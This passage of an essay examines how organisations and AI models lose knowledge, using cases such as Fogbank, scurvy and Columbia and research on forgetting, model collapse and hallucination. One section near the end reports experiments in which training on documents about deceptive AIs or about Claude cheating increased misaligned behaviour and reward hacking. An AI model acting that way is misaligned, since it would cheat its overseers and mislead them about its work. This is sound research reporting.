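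Applying any of these rates to research would be a mistake. A shipyard repeats the same work many times, so a decline shows in its output, whereas a laboratory that forgets a failed approach may not notice until somebody repeats it. The model also makes all knowledge fade at one rate, as AutoResearchClaw's half-life does. *Organizational forgetting Part I* (2020), a literature review, describes the field as fragmented, with separate groups using different methods to study knowledge depreciation, knowledge loss and unlearning. Individual cases are more informative about the mechanisms.

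### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed to make more of it to refurbish a type called the W76. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that NNSA had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone with expertise in making it had retired or left, and the factory was gone except for a small pilot plant.

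NNSA denied having forgotten anything. It attributed the trouble to the ordinary difficulty of starting production of a complex material from scratch, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made this harder (*NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009).

The failure gives some support to both accounts. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes an article explaining that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a modern plant to run it. The new product was purer than the old one and didn't work as intended. The original purification had left an impurity that subtly changed the material's structure, and a later step depended on that change. Nobody had documented or controlled this. Once engineers understood it, they added the impurity on purpose and monitored its level.

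The original makers could not have written down the crucial fact about their process, because they didn't know it. A more complete record of the raw materials might have helped, but only if the person writing it had included details that seemed irrelevant. When an old result might depend on something nobody noticed, it can be worth keeping the original materials or software as well as the description.

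GAO's total for recovering Fogbank is $69 million, made up of $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute, and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant on standby. The figure of $92 million often given in popular accounts counts the substitute twice. The recovery time, often given as five years, depends on where one starts counting. NNSA identified the risk in 2000, discovered faulty batches in March 2007, and began producing the material successfully in spring 2008.

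GAO also blamed much of the delay on management. The new plant started about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the refurbishment was delayed by almost exactly as long. NNSA had planned to use the pilot plant to relearn the process but moved some of the money to other programmes. In its own review of an earlier warhead, NNSA warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again." GAO found that NNSA had shelved the substitute in 2000 partly because it made that assumption. Fogbank is therefore good evidence that losing know-how causes trouble, but the $69 million doesn't measure how much trouble the loss caused.

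### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in 1966 with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Someone with tacit knowledge can do a task reliably but can't give adequate instructions for it. For example, someone who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they keep their balance. The Fogbank impurity is a slightly different case, since nobody knew that it mattered.

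In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if nuclear testing stopped and weapons designers retired without successors, their skill could disappear even though the documents survived. Anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent it. American designers told them that newcomers needed years of apprenticeship before they could be trusted to judge a design. Computer models of an explosion rely on approximations, and designers had learned from nuclear tests which ones to believe. MacKenzie and Spinardi supported their argument by pointing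 out that later nuclear programmes took considerable time and effort even when they had information from earlier ones. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the American bomb and still needed four years to build its own.

Two good objections suggest that tacit knowledge may save years of work without being indispensable. The first is that much of the time in a nuclear programme goes into producing the explosive material, which is slow however much the designers know. The second is that in the 1960s an American laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a credible design on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves expected that reinvention would be possible.

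Institutions try to preserve such knowledge in two ways, by improving the written record and by keeping people practising. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024) describes a research centre at Los Alamos whose librarians, archivists and historians supply old weapons information to current researchers. At the Ise shrine in Japan, builders replace the main buildings every 20 years, partly to pass on building techniques, so someone who learns on one rebuilding can teach on the next. Wars interrupted the cycle for more than a century, but it resumed. Practice is expensive when there is nothing to make. Part of the $24 million that NNSA spent on standby went on maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

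AI agents write down far more of their work than laboratory scientists do, which should leave less of it tacit. But a log may record which result an agent trusted without recording why, so a successor that reads the log may judge the next case differently.

### The lost cure for scurvy

In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon in the British navy, tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, two men to each. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The navy began to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, and scurvy soon became rare on its ships. Yet around 1900, doctors on polar expeditions were again unsure what caused the disease.

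Kenneth Carpenter's *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986) gives a more complicated history than the usual story, in which a new theory pushed out a remedy that worked. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. People used the names of the two fruits loosely and assumed that any acidic juice would prevent scurvy. But lime juice had much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed some of that. For a while the change did little visible harm, because steamships had shortened voyages and crews got fresh food before they fell ill.

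Then scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875 that had taken lime juice, which seemed to count against citrus fruit in general. Some doctors came to believe that scurvy was a kind of poisoning from badly preserved meat. This theory explained a good deal, including why explorers who ate fresh seal or bear stayed healthy, which we now attribute to the small amount of vitamin C in fresh meat. On Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, the doctors inspected tins of meat for decay, but the men still got scurvy.

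The remedy had therefore stopped working before the new theory took over. The rule that lemon juice prevents scurvy had survived, but the condition that the juice had to be from lemons and reasonably fresh had been lost. Nobody could have stated that condition properly in 1795, when vitamins were unknown, but people could have recorded which fruit they used and tested the replacement. Testing was difficult too, since it meant waiting months for sailors to fall ill. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich produced scurvy in guinea pigs, which happen to be among the few animals that cannot make their own vitamin C. Within about a decade, researchers in London had used animal experiments to show that lime juice was much weaker than lemon juice.

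### NASA's memory of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986 because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, so managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance.

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which there were pictures, and managers had again taken safe returns as reassurance. But those returns were weak evidence that the foam was harmless. If a foam strike had a 1% chance of destroying a shuttle, 60 flights in a row would still return safely about 55% of the time.

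The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its 2003 report to the similarities between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and concluded that NASA had never corrected the organisational causes of the first. After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters, but the shuttle programme still controlled much of the money for its own safety work. Engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit had to prove that there was a danger, when the programme should have had to prove that there wasn't. NASA also had a database of lessons learned, but auditors had reported in 2002 that managers did not routinely use it.

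The board also reproduced a slide that engineers had shown to managers during the flight. Its heading suggested that test data gave grounds for confidence. The most important condition was near the bottom, where a hurried reader could easily miss it. The tests had used foam of about 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit the wing was estimated at 1,920.

NASA still had the Challenger reports, and many of its staff remembered the accident. The board inferred from NASA's behaviour, with the benefit of hindsight, that it had forgotten the lesson. A critic could argue that NASA still knew the lesson but put its schedule first, in which case a better archive would have made little difference.

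The board contrasted NASA with the organisation that runs the US Navy's nuclear reactors. That organisation records the reason for every technical requirement, so anyone who wants to drop one can find out what it was for. Its director serves for at least eight years. Since 1996 it had also trained more than 5,000 of its people on the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident. The Navy programme has a very good safety record, but it differs from NASA in so many ways that nobody can say how much these practices contributed.

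### Remembering where the nuclear waste is

The most deliberate attempt to prevent forgetting concerns radioactive waste. Countries plan to bury the most dangerous waste deep underground, where it will remain hazardous for up to hundreds of thousands of years. The sites must be safe even if everybody forgets about them, but planners still want future generations to know what is there. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ran a programme on this from 2011 to 2018 and published the results in *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019).

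Records, knowledge and memory are different things. A record is selected information stored on a medium, with enough context and structure to be used later. Knowledge is the ability to understand and use the record. Memory is the awareness that what the record describes exists, and why. A sealed archive that nobody knows about preserves only records, while a village legend about a dangerous hill might preserve only memory.

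The programme examined 21 landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States to find out how people lose such information. The main causes were human, including poor or uncopied records, retirements, bankruptcies, lack of money and deliberate destruction. Technical failure and the decay of documents mattered least. Where nobody had specifically planned to keep the information, it disappeared within decades. Some information still existed but was in the wrong part of an organisation. In one nuclear project, reconstructing a minimum of the lost information took more than a quarter of the total time and exposed workers to extra radiation.

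The investigators went looking for sites with problems, so these cases of loss don't show what share of sites kept their records. Still, they span a few decades, about as long as many research questions stay open, so the landfills are a better guide for research than speculation about the distant future.

NEA recommends combining several methods from a list of 35, including archives, markers, time capsules, local traditions, land-use controls and international agreements. The methods should differ in their medium, their location and the people responsible for them, and each should refer to others. The reasoning is partly arithmetical. If each of $n$ independent routes has a probability $p$ of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is

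$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If three routes each have an independent 50% chance of preserving a question, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If there is also a 20% chance of a single event that destroys all three, such as the bankruptcy of the company that runs them, the chance falls to 70%. Adding a fourth route within the same company would raise it to 75%, while moving one of the three outside the company would raise it to 80%.

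Two of the methods were new. The set of essential records should let specialists understand the repository, and the key information file is a single document for everyone else. The records have to be selected because the alternative, as the NEA puts it, is "keep everything, find nothing." A research group could do the same by writing a short account of an open question and referring readers from it to a selected set of experiments and failures.

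NEA would also prefer future people to be able to make informed decisions about the waste, including a decision to dig it up. Earlier designers had wanted to frighten people off, for instance with a landscape of giant thorns. Markers can backfire because a strange monument may attract the curious. Japan has long-term warnings in the form of stones that mark how far past tsunamis reached. One at Aneyoshi tells people not to build below it, and the village above it escaped the 2011 tsunami. In other places, people had built below the stones.

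Rules give only limited protection against forgetting. The NEA compared regulations in 12 countries and found that all require some records, but none requires anyone to maintain the ability to understand those records. The rules also contain little about who takes over when today's agencies cease to exist, although the risk of loss can be particularly high during a handover.

An NEA expert group has continued the work. NEA's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2023) summarises a November 2022 workshop at a visitor centre in Dessel, Belgium. The national waste agency developed the centre with local partnerships near a planned disposal site, and it gives residents a reason to keep talking about the site. It is unknown whether the centre, or anything else on the list, will still work in 300 years. The evidence about how people forget is reasonably good, but the proposed remedies are mostly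 sensible guesses.

### Staff turnover at AI laboratories

In September and October 2026, several safety staff left the two best-known AI companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

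David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026).

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

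These reports establish that people left and that the two sides disagree about why. None gives evidence that either company lost knowledge as a result. Any claim that they did is an inference from cases like the ambulance companies, where turnover did measurable harm.

The inference is more plausible for some kinds of knowledge than for others. OpenAI still has Robinson's published reports, but it may have less access to the reasons for leaving out a test or wording a finding cautiously if nobody wrote them down. Some expertise also depends on working relationships, as kingcnut notes, and a successor would have to rebuild the ones the dismissed researchers had with outside evaluators. But AI companies have code histories, internal messages and agents' logs on a scale that no wartime shipyard had, and models that can search them. People who leave may also take their general understanding to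 a university or another laboratory, where it remains available to the field.

Knowledge could also be lost when people stay. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. If they are right, employees may stop recording doubts about a result, and later readers won't know that anyone questioned it. Outsiders could hardly detect this failure to capture knowledge. OpenAI's denial concerns its reasons for the dismissals and doesn't settle how other employees reacted.

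The companies could look for such losses themselves by asking new staff to explain why a particular safety test exists, or by counting how often a team repeats an experiment that an earlier team had finished. Brachet and David's method would also separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of skills going unused. It needs data on who did which work and how well it went, and AI companies probably have more of that than ambulance services do.

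## What retraining keeps and what it overwrites

When an expert leaves an AI company, the company can train its next model on the code, papers and messages they leave behind, and the model may retain some of what the expert knew. But training can also erase older knowledge, make unusual ideas less common, and reward a model for answering when it should report that nobody knows. Even when training adds a correction to the model's weights, the older belief can remain there and still determine the model's answer.

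### What further training erases

Further training adjusts a model's existing weights to fit new data, and nothing in the basic procedure protects what the model could do before. Many tasks depend on the same weights, so a change that improves a model's Spanish can make its English worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in small networks that learned one set of sums and lost it while learning the next.

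Forgetting is still easy to reproduce. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny language model on four tasks in turn, including adding three-digit numbers and sorting digits. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

Larger models that go through ordinary commercial training forget much less. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training with the versions they started from, using 12 public tests. They went question by question, because an average can hide forgetting: remembering one American president doesn't make up for losing another. Their basic measure is the share of $N$ questions on which a right answer became wrong:

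$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{right before, wrong after}\}$$

A model could score 70% both before and after training, yet have lost 10% of the questions and gained a different 10%. On a multiple-choice test, some of those losses are only lucky guesses that later turned unlucky. With $k$ options, and scores of $a$ before training and $b$ after it, the expected share of such cases is

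$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

With four options this comes to 3%, so real forgetting would be about 7%.

Measured this way, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved, and larger models generally forgot less. Some of the measured losses came from answers that were hard to grade rather than from lost knowledge. For example, one kind of model, trained heavily on code, would answer a question about a president and then continue into a block of code. The models tested were openly available and dated from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to today's largest models. If the pattern does hold, an isolated finding such as the Tsit5 failure is more likely to be forgotten than a general skill such as solving differential equations.

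*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, which hold one row of numbers, called weights, for each token the model can produce. The affected rows are those for tokens that rarely occur in the new data. The usual training method, Adam, divides each adjustment by a running measure of how large recent adjustments have been, so a weight that receives only tiny adjustments can still move by nearly a full step. Raising one constant in that division, for the output rows only, makes those steps smaller. In models with up to 12 billion weights, this removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven set-ups where training was stable. Repairing the rows afterwards recovered less than 5%, so a developer has to act before the knowledge is lost.

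The older remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new. Outsiders rarely have that data, but a language model can produce an imitation of it. Marek and colleagues had the model write text before the new training began, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how heavily the old predictions count. In the tiny model, the forgetting disappeared. In a more realistic test, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama learned to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge hardly fell.

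Replay stops working when a language model reaches its storage capacity, which is roughly two to four bits of information per parameter. A model with 6 million parameters that had already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English, while one that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter could retain both. This matters for small, cheap models, which developers sometimes train on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

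The tests in these experiments covered broad abilities and common facts, so a model could pass all of them after losing a finding that it had seen only a few times. This gap in the evidence matters for research because text that a model writes for itself mostly contains what it writes often, and may leave such findings out.

### How rare ideas thin out

The same weakness becomes more serious when a developer trains an entirely new model on text that an old one wrote. Suppose one text in every 1,000 mentions a particular hypothesis about the fault in the Boltzmann solver. A developer takes a random sample of 1,000 texts from the current model and trains the next model only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the hypothesis is

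$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training sample exactly. If the hypothesis is missing from the sample, neither the next model nor any later one will produce it. If it appears once, it faces the same 37% risk of disappearing in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and about 84% after ten. Occasionally, the hypothesis becomes more common by chance.

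For an idea with frequency $q$ in a sample of $M$ texts, the chance of losing it in one round is roughly $e^{-qM}$, where $qM$ is the expected number of copies in the sample. An idea with five expected copies has less than a 1% chance of vanishing. Real training sets contain billions of texts, so an idea found in one text per 1,000 is safe. The ideas in danger are those with only a handful of copies anywhere, which probably include most failed approaches.

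*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this process famous under the name model collapse. In the paper's simplest mathematical case, only one idea remains in the end, and each idea's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. The researchers also trained successive generations of OPT-125m, a small language model, each on text from the one before. Later generations predicted real text less well and began to produce sequences that the first model never would have. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a remark about translation into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

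The main reply, as that last result suggests, is that nobody has to throw the original texts away. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object that many of the best-known studies delete all earlier data after each generation, which real developers don't do. They cite work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found in 2024 that adding new text to the old avoids collapse. In the solver example, the text with the hypothesis would then stay in the training set for good and could not be lost by chance, though its share would shrink. After nine more batches of the same size, the original texts would make up a tenth of the set.

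Theorists still disagree, partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Two teams looked at the same graph, on which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the model had got worse, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing. According to *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), keeping the data prevents collapse if the models are mathematically well-behaved, but some models collapse anyway. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its data grows, though this is different from getting steadily worse. A recent survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), recommends keeping the share of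 real data high, which fits most of these results.

The definition of model collapse that matters for open questions is the disappearance of rare material. Schaeffer and colleagues take this threat seriously, although they think the general alarm is exaggerated. A model's average performance can remain good while minority hypotheses disappear from its output.

Measurements of deployed models are more reassuring than the theory. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) counted the different factual claims models made about a topic and found that the variety generally increased over time. Letting a model retrieve documents increased it further. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the earlier measurements, noting that newer models have improved but still offer less variety than a web search. A researcher looking for neglected explanations should therefore search the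 literature as well as ask a model.

### When users repeat a model's views back to it

Keeping human text in the training data helps only if that text contains independent thinking. Suppose a model suggests that the solver's fault lies in its treatment of the early universe, and several researchers believe this and repeat it in their notes. The next model trains on those notes and states the idea more confidently. The researchers take this as a second opinion, even though the project has gained no evidence.

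Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop takes over. In their model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making their own noisy measurements, tells an AI what they currently believe, and hears back the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs. They treat that summary as independent, although it contains their own opinion. Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If

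$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1$$

everyone eventually arrives at the truth. Above 1, the group settles on a false value and becomes ever more certain of it, however many measurements it makes. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

The threshold is easy to cross in the mathematical model, but the model assumes that the weights stay fixed and that nobody notices the loop. Real people check facts, and they may trust a summary less as the group behind it grows. Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that discussed four contentious topics, including population decline. Over repeated rounds, the agents converged on one extreme or the other. But they received none of the new evidence that would normally pull a scientific community back.

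Their third piece of evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 real users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. If the loop exists, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start to fall faster when a newly trained version replaces an old one. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, this happened at all three version changes the researchers could test. The overall trends were less clear. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops happen.

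Lock-in is a plausible danger, but the evidence for it is suggestive and none of it concerns scientific questions. Still, it takes little effort to note where a researcher's opinion came from, so that a developer can avoid counting the old model's guess as human support.

### Why models answer questions that should stay open

A model might retain an open question accurately and still treat it as settled too early. Most tests for language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A best guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Training for a high score therefore favours guessing even when $p$ is tiny.

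Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. One answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while the other answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the first model ahead.

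They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and charging for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, and a model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure.

Besides the effect of grading, Kalai and colleagues argue that a newly trained model will tend to make errors on facts that appear only once in its training data, because it has no pattern to learn them from. They expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear just once. A new model can therefore easily lose a rare finding and replace it with an invented one.

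Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is calculated only on the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those it answered wrongly instead of declining. The firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

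The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't get right, not among all its answers. At that rate, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines about 16. A less knowledgeable model with 20 right answers and a rate of only 40% would give 32 wrong ones. The rate shows what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, and the 4% shows that habitual guessing is avoidable.

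All of those questions have known answers, though, so a low rate shows that a model can recognise its own ignorance, but not that it can recognise when a whole field doesn't know the answer. If asked how many colours are needed to colour the infinite plane so that no two points one unit apart match, a good model would say that 5, 6 and 7 are all still possible. "Seven" would be a guess, and "I don't know" would leave out most of what people have learned. Test designers seldom include such questions because graders want a single right answer. They could use questions that were open on a stated date and give credit for naming exactly the answers that were still possible then.

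Research needs guesses, so a model should be willing to speculate about the solver, but it should label its guess as a hypothesis.

### When a new fact loses to an old one

Developers sometimes use knowledge editing to change one thing a model has learned without retraining all of it. A well-known method, ROME, alters a middle layer of the network so that the model gives a new answer about a particular subject. This can work for a single fact, but Gao and colleagues point out that edits fail to spread to facts that follow logically from the new one. After an edit changed a conjecture's status to "disproved", a model might still recommend it to a student as a good unsolved problem. The weights also don't record the source of the edited fact, so nobody can cite it or cleanly withdraw it, and the edit has to be redone for the next model.

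Gao and colleagues also cite a finding that accuracy on newly inserted facts fell from 68% to 16% as the model's existing belief grew stronger. The finding comes from *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026), which tested something narrower than retraining. In that study, a second network read a document and, in under a second, produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a model that otherwise stayed the same. The researchers then asked 194 questions on which the document contradicted common knowledge, for example by saying that the capital of France had moved to Lyon. They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the document.

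In the quarter of questions where the unmodified model, Gemma-2B, gave the original fact the lowest probability, the adapter overrode that fact 68% of the time. In the quarter where Gemma-2B gave it the highest probability, the adapter did so only 16% of the time. Adding new knowledge was easier than correcting old knowledge, with almost 97% accuracy on documents about invented companies and people, where the model had no earlier belief.

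Cheng and colleagues explain the results as a contest of strength. Let $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ be the lead that the old answer has in the original model's scores, and $\Delta_{\text{adapter}}$ the shift that the adapter produces towards the new answer. The new answer wins if

$$\Delta_{\text{adapter}} > \Delta_{\text{prior}}$$

They report that this rule matched the outcome on all 194 questions and call this the strongest form of validation they could produce. The match is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a shift larger than the old answer's lead puts the new answer ahead by simple arithmetic. Another experiment provides better support. They amplified the most active parts of the adapter when the original model answered confidently, and accuracy on the best-established facts rose from 46% to 71%.

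A repeat on another model, Mistral-7B, supports the main finding less firmly. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 59% for weak and moderate beliefs and dropped to 19% only for the strongest, which covered just 16 questions. Counting resistance as failure is also odd here, because it is sensible for a model to keep answering Paris after reading one document about Lyon. But the adapter faces the same resistance when the document is right.

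Putting the document in the prompt worked much better, as long as the prompt also included an instruction to trust it. On the 130 harder questions, Gemma-2B's answers matched the document 64% of the time without that instruction and 99% with it. Mistral-7B reached 98% without the instruction, on a smaller set of questions.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, tested which source Qwen3-8B follows when its prompt, an adapter and its original knowledge conflict. On 3,268 questions that the model could already answer correctly, they gave it one false fact in the prompt and a different one through the adapter. It followed the prompt 57% of the time, the adapter 27%, and its original knowledge 9%, and the remaining answers matched none of them. It tended to follow its original knowledge when it had been most certain of it. When the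 researchers swapped the two false facts, the model still followed the prompt in 71% of the cases where it had done so before, so where a fact appeared mattered more than its content.

They also asked the model questions that required combining facts from the different sources, which it could not do reliably. That is a serious limitation for research, where a new result is often useful only in combination with an old one.

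The experiments used small models and quickly trained adapters. Full retraining on many texts should change beliefs more thoroughly. But the results support keeping corrections in a readable record and adding them to the prompt when they matter.

### Solved problems that a model calls open

The status of a research question is the kind of fact that needs correcting, because it can change after a model is trained. A model whose training data ended in April 2026 would classify Erdős's unit distance conjecture as open, which was correct until the conjecture was disproved in May.

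Retraining may not fix this at once. By 2026 mathematicians had been describing the conjecture as unsolved for eighty years, and a new model's training data would contain all of that writing alongside a few months of reports that the conjecture was false. The older texts were correct when written, so filtering for accuracy would not obviously remove them. If models learn mainly from how often a statement occurs, they could keep describing the conjecture as unsolved for another generation or more.

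Nobody can yet say how many newer texts would be enough. Cheng and colleagues assume that a belief strengthens with the logarithm of how often the fact appears in training, so going from 10 texts to 100 would add as much strength as going from 100 to 1,000. But they did not have the training data to count appearances, and the substitute they used, the general frequency of the answer words, had almost no correlation with the strength of the belief. A dramatic solution attracts a burst of attention, which helps models learn that the problem is solved. A minor problem that an agent settles in an appendix gets no such attention, so models could keep treating it as open for much longer.

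An agent that treats a solved problem as open may spend days rediscovering the solution, and one trained on a premature announcement of a solution may ignore a question that still needs work. The developer can supply a dated list and instruct the agent to rely on it over memory. The list also has to be kept current, which is hard even for an owner as careful as Bloom.

### Training on open problems deliberately

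A developer might deliberately include open problems in the training data, along with failed approaches and partial evidence, so that a model could make connections nobody asked about. For example, an agent working on wave equations might find that its new method removes the obstacle in an older problem. If the older problem were recorded only in a file, the agent would make that connection only if it searched the file.

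One page per problem probably would not be enough for reliable recall. A developer could have a model write several accounts of each problem, but they would all derive from one source and repeat any error in it. Each account should also give a date, as in "open in December 2026", because "open" alone becomes false once the problem is solved.

Memorizing a long list of unsolved problems might also make a model give up on them sooner, if newer models make little progress on problems they believe to be unsolved, as GPT-5.2 did. A developer could no longer hide a problem's status by leaving it out of the prompt, because the model would already know it.

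Training on open problems also makes it harder to measure progress. If a test question and its answer are in the training data, a high score may reflect memory. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new questions to match a popular set of school mathematics problems. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new questions, though the leading models did almost as well. An open problem has no answer to leak at first, but published partial results can reveal much of the solution, and later proofs reveal the rest. A model trained on the proofs that OpenAI released in October could solve many of the Erdős benchmark's problems by recall.

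Test designers often put a unique string of characters, called a canary, into their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Putting canaries in every list of open problems would protect the tests, but it would also keep the problems out of successors' weights, when the goal is for successors to learn them. A reasonable compromise is to train on most problems and hold back a smaller private set for testing.

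A further worry is that descriptions of AI safety problems often include AIs that deceive people or resist control, and a model might learn from them that AIs behave this way. Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AIs increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut a misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to be helpful and harmless weakened both effects but did not remove them. Kutasov and colleagues' results from using stories and constitutional documents on Claude are consistent with these findings.

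An earlier Anthropic experiment provides evidence on the other side. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues trained models on documents asserting that Claude cheats on its tasks. The models cheated more, but training similar to what Anthropic uses for its products removed the most severe behaviour. Lindsey's warning that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts also suggests that good stories may help less than hoped and bad ones may do less harm. Both experiments also added large numbers of documents written to push models in one direction. A few hundred technical problem statements would be a tiny part of a modern training set, so their effect is likely to be much smaller.

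Leaving the material out also has a drawback, because a model that has never read about deceptive AIs would be less able to help researchers detect them. Developers could keep the technical content and describe the failure accurately, as a fault that people are working to fix. They could also train two small models that differ only in whether their training data included the open problems, then compare how the models behave, how readily they attempt the problems, and how often they state the problems' current status correctly.

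## Passing notes and records from one model to the next

A developer can also give the new model the old model's files without changing the new model's weights. When the solver project moves from Opus 4.6 to a newer model, the newer model opens a progress file that Opus 4.6 wrote about its own work. The writer is the model that writes a memory, and the reader is the model that later uses it. Many well-known memory tests use the same model in both roles, so they can't measure what is lost in a handover.

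### One history stored in four ways

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, changed the model and kept everything else fixed. They scripted 48 synthetic histories, each with 160 questions about single facts, changes over time, contradictions, chains of facts and alternative names. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from its training, and a program could mark them exactly. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, took turns as writer and reader. Goyal and Ray compared four formats:

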